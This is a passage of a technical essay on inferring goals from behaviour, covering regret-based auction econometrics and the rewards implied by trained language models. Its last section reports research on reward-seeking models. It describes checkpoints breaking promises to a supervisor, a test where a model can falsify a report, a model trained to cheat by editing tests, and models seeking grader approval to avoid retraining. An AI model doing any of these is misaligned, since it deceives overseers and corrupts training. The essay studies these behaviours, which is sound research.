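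The minimax rule needs a bounded set too, since otherwise every policy's worst-case loss can be infinite. Even when the set is bounded, finding the minimax policy for a new environment is computationally hard in general.

### Where the bound could come from

To use these methods, someone must know how much value the demonstrators lose, but that loss is measured in units of the unknown reward. For example, we could use lap times to measure how far an amateur racing driver is behind a professional. But if lap time were the whole reward, we would already know the reward and have nothing to infer, and if drivers also care about safety, lap times measure only part of the loss.

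A relative bound avoids the problem of units. We could test people on tasks with known rewards and find, for example, that they lose at most 20 percent of the gap between the best and worst policies. In the two-action example, a 20 percent limit excludes every reversed preference, however weak, because the woman would lose 90 percent of the gap under any of them. In general, a limit below half the gap cannot allow both a reward and its negative, unless all policies are equally good. But the set of feasible rewards may not be convex, which makes it harder to search, and the observer has to assume that people are as skilled in the new task as in the test.

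Economists have tried to infer the bound and the goal together. In online advertising auctions, an analyst sees the bids and knows how they determine clicks and payments, but doesn't know the value of a click to each bidder. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) assumes that bidders learn well enough to have low regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have done much better in hindsight. The paper defines the set of all value and regret pairs that fit the bids, and shows that this set is convex.

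Suppose a bidder gets 50 clicks a day for $20. A higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks for another $10, and a lower bid would have brought 10 fewer clicks and saved $12. If a click is worth $v$ dollars to her, her regret is at least $10v-10$ and at least $12-10v$. No value of $v$ makes both zero or less, so she must be making mistakes. Her regret is smallest, at $1 a day, if a click is worth $1.10 to her. But she may also value a click at $1.50 and have a regret of $5 a day.

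*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes one way to choose from the set, which is to take the point with the smallest regret, where the bidder looks most competent. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied this rule to 120 bidders in an experiment, considering whole-number values from 1 to 60, and found a single value that minimized regret for all but one bidder. A unique estimate can still be wrong if the bidder's real regret is larger than the minimum.

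Even this method depends on knowing part of the reward. Payments are in dollars, which fixes the scale of the reward and rules out a bidder who is indifferent to everything. Without that knowledge, the smallest loss that fits any behaviour would be zero, because every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward.

For the same reason, an observer may not notice that a bound is too tight. With a bound of 0.02 in the two-action example, the set excludes the true reward but isn't empty, so every guarantee that assumes the set contains the true reward fails. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and the penalties for violating the bounds. The penalties alone can't show when to stop, since the constant reward never violates a bound, so the validation data have to include independent evidence of what the demonstrators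 want.

A bound that is too loose is safer, because the true reward stays in the set and worst-case guarantees remain valid. But the guarantees are weaker, and the set contains more wrong rewards that a rule for selecting a single reward could return. If the observer in the machine example allowed the apprentice a loss of 6 instead of 2, the reward for running a worn machine could be as low as −3.

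## Inferring the objective of a trained language model

Outside a simulation, an observer can rarely check an inferred reward, because nobody knows the true one. Trained language models are a partial exception, because a researcher who trains a model can infer a reward from its answers and compare it with the reward she used.

Here the policy is the model, the state is the prompt and the action is a complete answer. Most of this research treats each answer as a single decision, so there are no future rewards to separate from immediate ones. Inferring the reward is still difficult because training rarely reaches the exact optimum, a network can't represent every policy, and different rewards may agree on all the answers that anyone has compared.

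### The reward implied by a change in probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the version they started with. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, the objective is

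$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

In this formula $\beta$ is a temperature, not the inverse temperature of the earlier sections. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divides by a number $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

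$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that uses this identity to train models on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Anyone who knows $\beta$ and can compute both models' probabilities can also use the identity in reverse to calculate the implied reward, the first term on the right.

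Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, the identity gives the difference in reward between two answers to that prompt. It doesn't give the difference between answers to different prompts, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, we could learn how much better one poem is than another written for the same prompt, but not whether a good poem gets a higher reward than a good proof. This limitation is harmless unless the model can influence which prompts it receives.

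The identity holds only at the exact optimum. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a prompt has two answers that were equally likely before training. If their true rewards differ by 1, the odds at the optimum are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. The table shows what happens if training stops earlier, and adds a second task with a smaller difference in true reward.

| Task | True gap | Odds at the optimum | Odds when training stops | Implied gap |
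|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 22,026 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.5 | 148 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 0.46 |

An observer who trusted the identity would conclude that the second task matters about twice as much as the first, when it actually matters half as much.

The first model is still some way from its optimum, but the implied gap can be wrong even when the model gets close. At odds of 999 to 1, its reward minus the penalty is only 0.02 percent below the maximum, yet the implied gap is 0.69 instead of 1. The value loss is flat near the optimum, as it was for the linear-quadratic controller. An answer that the model gives one time in a thousand hardly affects its average reward, but the logarithm of that answer's probability determines the implied gap.

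### When the network can't represent the best policy

The identity also assumes that training can set the probability of every answer separately. Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express. The closest reward depends on which pairs of answers people compared.

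In the paper's example, three answers have rewards 2, 3 and 1 and are equally likely at first. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises $\theta$ to make the first answer more likely. This also lowers the probability of the second answer, the best one. The implied reward then ranks the second answer last, and the model's average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited data and no errors in the comparisons.

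Maximising the true reward directly would help, but the identity would still not hold. When $\beta$ is large, the best available $\theta$ is about $-1/(2\beta)$, so the implied rewards are about −0.5, 0.5 and 0. These rank the best answer first but reverse the order of the other two. The trained model is the best model in its class, as the controller with a coarse knob was.

### Reconstructing a known training reward

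Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested reward inference on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using the negative of a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then paired toxic outputs from before training with non-toxic outputs from after training, and fitted a linear function of the model's internal representation that scored the later outputs higher.

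On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the reward inferred from the smaller model classified 84 percent correctly, and the reward inferred from the larger model classified 89 percent correctly. Both did slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the training reward. So the method found a good detector of toxic text, but not an exact copy of the training reward, since an exact copy would have made the same mistakes as the classifier.

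Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models on the inferred rewards. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4 percent to 6.7 percent with the true reward and 6.2 percent with the inferred one. The larger model's fell from 23.7 percent to 22.2 percent with the true reward and 22.3 percent with the inferred one, which is weak evidence because even training on the true reward had so little effect. In a run where the smaller model's original training had gone badly, the inferred reward was right only half the time, and training on it raised the probability to 16.5 percent.

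The researchers already knew that toxicity was the relevant property and chose their data accordingly. An auditor who didn't know what a model's training had rewarded would have to guess which prompts might reveal it.

Later work replaces the fixed margin with a logistic model, which has a direct connection to the implied reward. Suppose we see two outputs, $a$ and $b$, for the same prompt. One comes from the trained model and the other from the reference model, but we don't know which. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that $a$ came from the trained model are

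$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward function, a logistic fit to such pairs therefore converges to the implied reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The fit needs only samples, not probabilities, but it is misleading whenever the identity is misleading.

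Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, fit a logistic model of this kind but keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. They update the distribution in rounds, check that it narrows, and use the remaining uncertainty to flag unfamiliar prompts. This reports ambiguity better, but if training stopped at 9 to 1, the distribution would narrow around the wrong reward gap.

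### Ranking answers correctly without recovering the reward

The usual test of an inferred reward is how often it agrees with held-out preferences. This checks which answer in each pair has the higher reward, but not how much higher. Suppose three answers have true rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, and inferred rewards 1, 0.1 and 0. The inferred rewards order every pair correctly. But if we use them to choose between always giving the middle answer and tossing a coin between the other two, we will choose the coin toss, because its average inferred reward is 0.5 and the middle answer's is 0.1. The coin toss's average true reward is also 0.5, while the middle answer's is 0.9.

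Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning from Failures* that one of the two kinds of success can occur in practice without the other. They trained models with up to 410 million parameters to be less toxic and collected 20,000 pairs of outputs for each model. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a larger difference between the scores of the two outputs. They identified failures either from true toxicity labels or from small differences in inferred reward.

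The table shows their results for Pythia-410M. The F1 score measures classification performance, and higher is better. The distance is a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Treatment of failures | F1, maximum margin | Distance, maximum margin | F1, maximum entropy | Distance, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 0.747 | 0.686 | 0.760 | 0.709 |
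| Found from true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Found from small differences | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The method in the last row has the best classifiers and the rewards furthest from the true reward. According to the paper's text, this method has the smallest distance, but the paper's figures contradict that. None of the distances is close to zero.

Patel and colleagues prove that their extra constraints shrink the set of feasible rewards, but a smaller set is more accurate only if the constraints are true. If two outputs are both harmless, their true rewards may be almost equal, and requiring a clear difference forces the inferred rewards further apart than the true ones. This could explain the larger distances. It also fits their finding that the method can do worse than standard inference when few pairs contrast a toxic output with a harmless one.

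Training a new model on the inferred reward is a more demanding test than comparing typical answers, because training can exploit errors that the comparison would miss. In one such test by Patel and colleagues, toxicity fell to about 6 percent with the failure-aware reward, 9 percent with standard inference and 4 percent with the true reward. *IR³* (2026) recommends the same test because a reward can correlate well with the true one but differ where it most affects training. Its retrained models kept 96 to 99 percent of the original improvement. But these models started from the same reference model as the originals, so the results don't show that the reward would work for a different model or task.

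The implied reward can fail even when answers are reworded without changing their meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with an explicit reward, which comes from a linear layer on top of the same language model. Both used the same data and the same loss. In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both rewards ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward remained perfect, but the implied reward almost always reversed the preference and was right only about 2 percent of the time.

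Their explanation is that the implied reward depends on the probabilities of particular words. Making "yes" more likely at the start of an answer lowers the probability of alternatives such as "sure", even though both express agreement. An explicit reward instead depends on the model's internal representation, which is similar for answers with similar meanings.

Razin and colleagues then tested six models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows how often each reward ranked pairs correctly.

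| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar questions | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |

The implied reward did better when a model trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so it doesn't always generalise worse. But an observer who infers a model's goal from its probabilities can't assume that the inferred goal depends on what a response means rather than how it is worded.

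In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model on closed routes that visit every point of a network once. Its implied reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, yet the model never produced a correct route. An observer who saw only its answers could not have told that it ranked correct routes higher.

### Testing between named goals

Another approach is to specify a few possible goals and test which of them influence behaviour. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake, given an honest rating from one to five stars. They then fitted a model of polite speech with weights for being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two. When they told the models to be informative or kind, the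 weights moved in the expected direction. During preference training, the weights changed most in the first quarter. The weights are easy to interpret, but the method has to attribute every choice to these three goals, even if something else caused it.

A harder case is a model that may have learned to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. A second environment might distinguish the two models, but researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what the model had learned about its situation (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of each model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's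 documents stated that the grader rewards one way of writing code and that users prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Changing both parties' preferences is essential. In early experiments, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and the models inferred from it what the other parties preferred. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that wanted to please users might follow the grader's preference because it took that as evidence of what users want.

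The Boltzmann model shows what the comparison measures. Suppose one option is worth $b$ more than the other to the model on its own merits, and approval adds $w_G$ if it comes from the grader and $w_D$ if it comes from the other party. At temperature $\alpha$, the log-odds of choosing the first option are $(b+w_G-w_D)/\alpha$ in one copy and $(b-w_G+w_D)/\alpha$ in the other. The difference is

$$\frac{2(w_G-w_D)}{\alpha}.$$

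The model's own taste $b$ cancels, leaving only how much more the grader's approval counts than the other party's, relative to the randomness of the model's choices.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for the grader and leadership versions in all four coding tests. The version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of the four. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training did move it towards users, but not far enough.

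They then studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
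|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in log-odds is 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

A general fall in temperature could also widen the difference without any change in the weights, but this explanation is unlikely. It should widen the differences between other pairs of parties too, and in 14 coding tests the differences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little during training, while the grader's advantage over each other party grew on average.

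The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat by editing the tests for its code. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, similar training raised the shift from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger shifts suggest that these models had learned more than just this way of cheating.

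A small difference is hard to interpret, because the model may not have learned the documents' content or may not recall it during the task. A large difference shows only that the grader outweighs the other party in that kind of task. A third influence, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, could still outweigh both. The extra training on documents might also change the model in other ways. The evidence that the grader's influence grows during training comes from a single run.

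The method also cannot show why a model seeks the grader's approval. One model might value approval for its own sake, while another might seek it to avoid being retrained and so protect a different goal. Both would follow the grader as long as its judgement affected them, but the second would have no reason to do so once it no longer expected consequences. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because it varied the grader's preferences but not whether its judgement would have consequences for the model.
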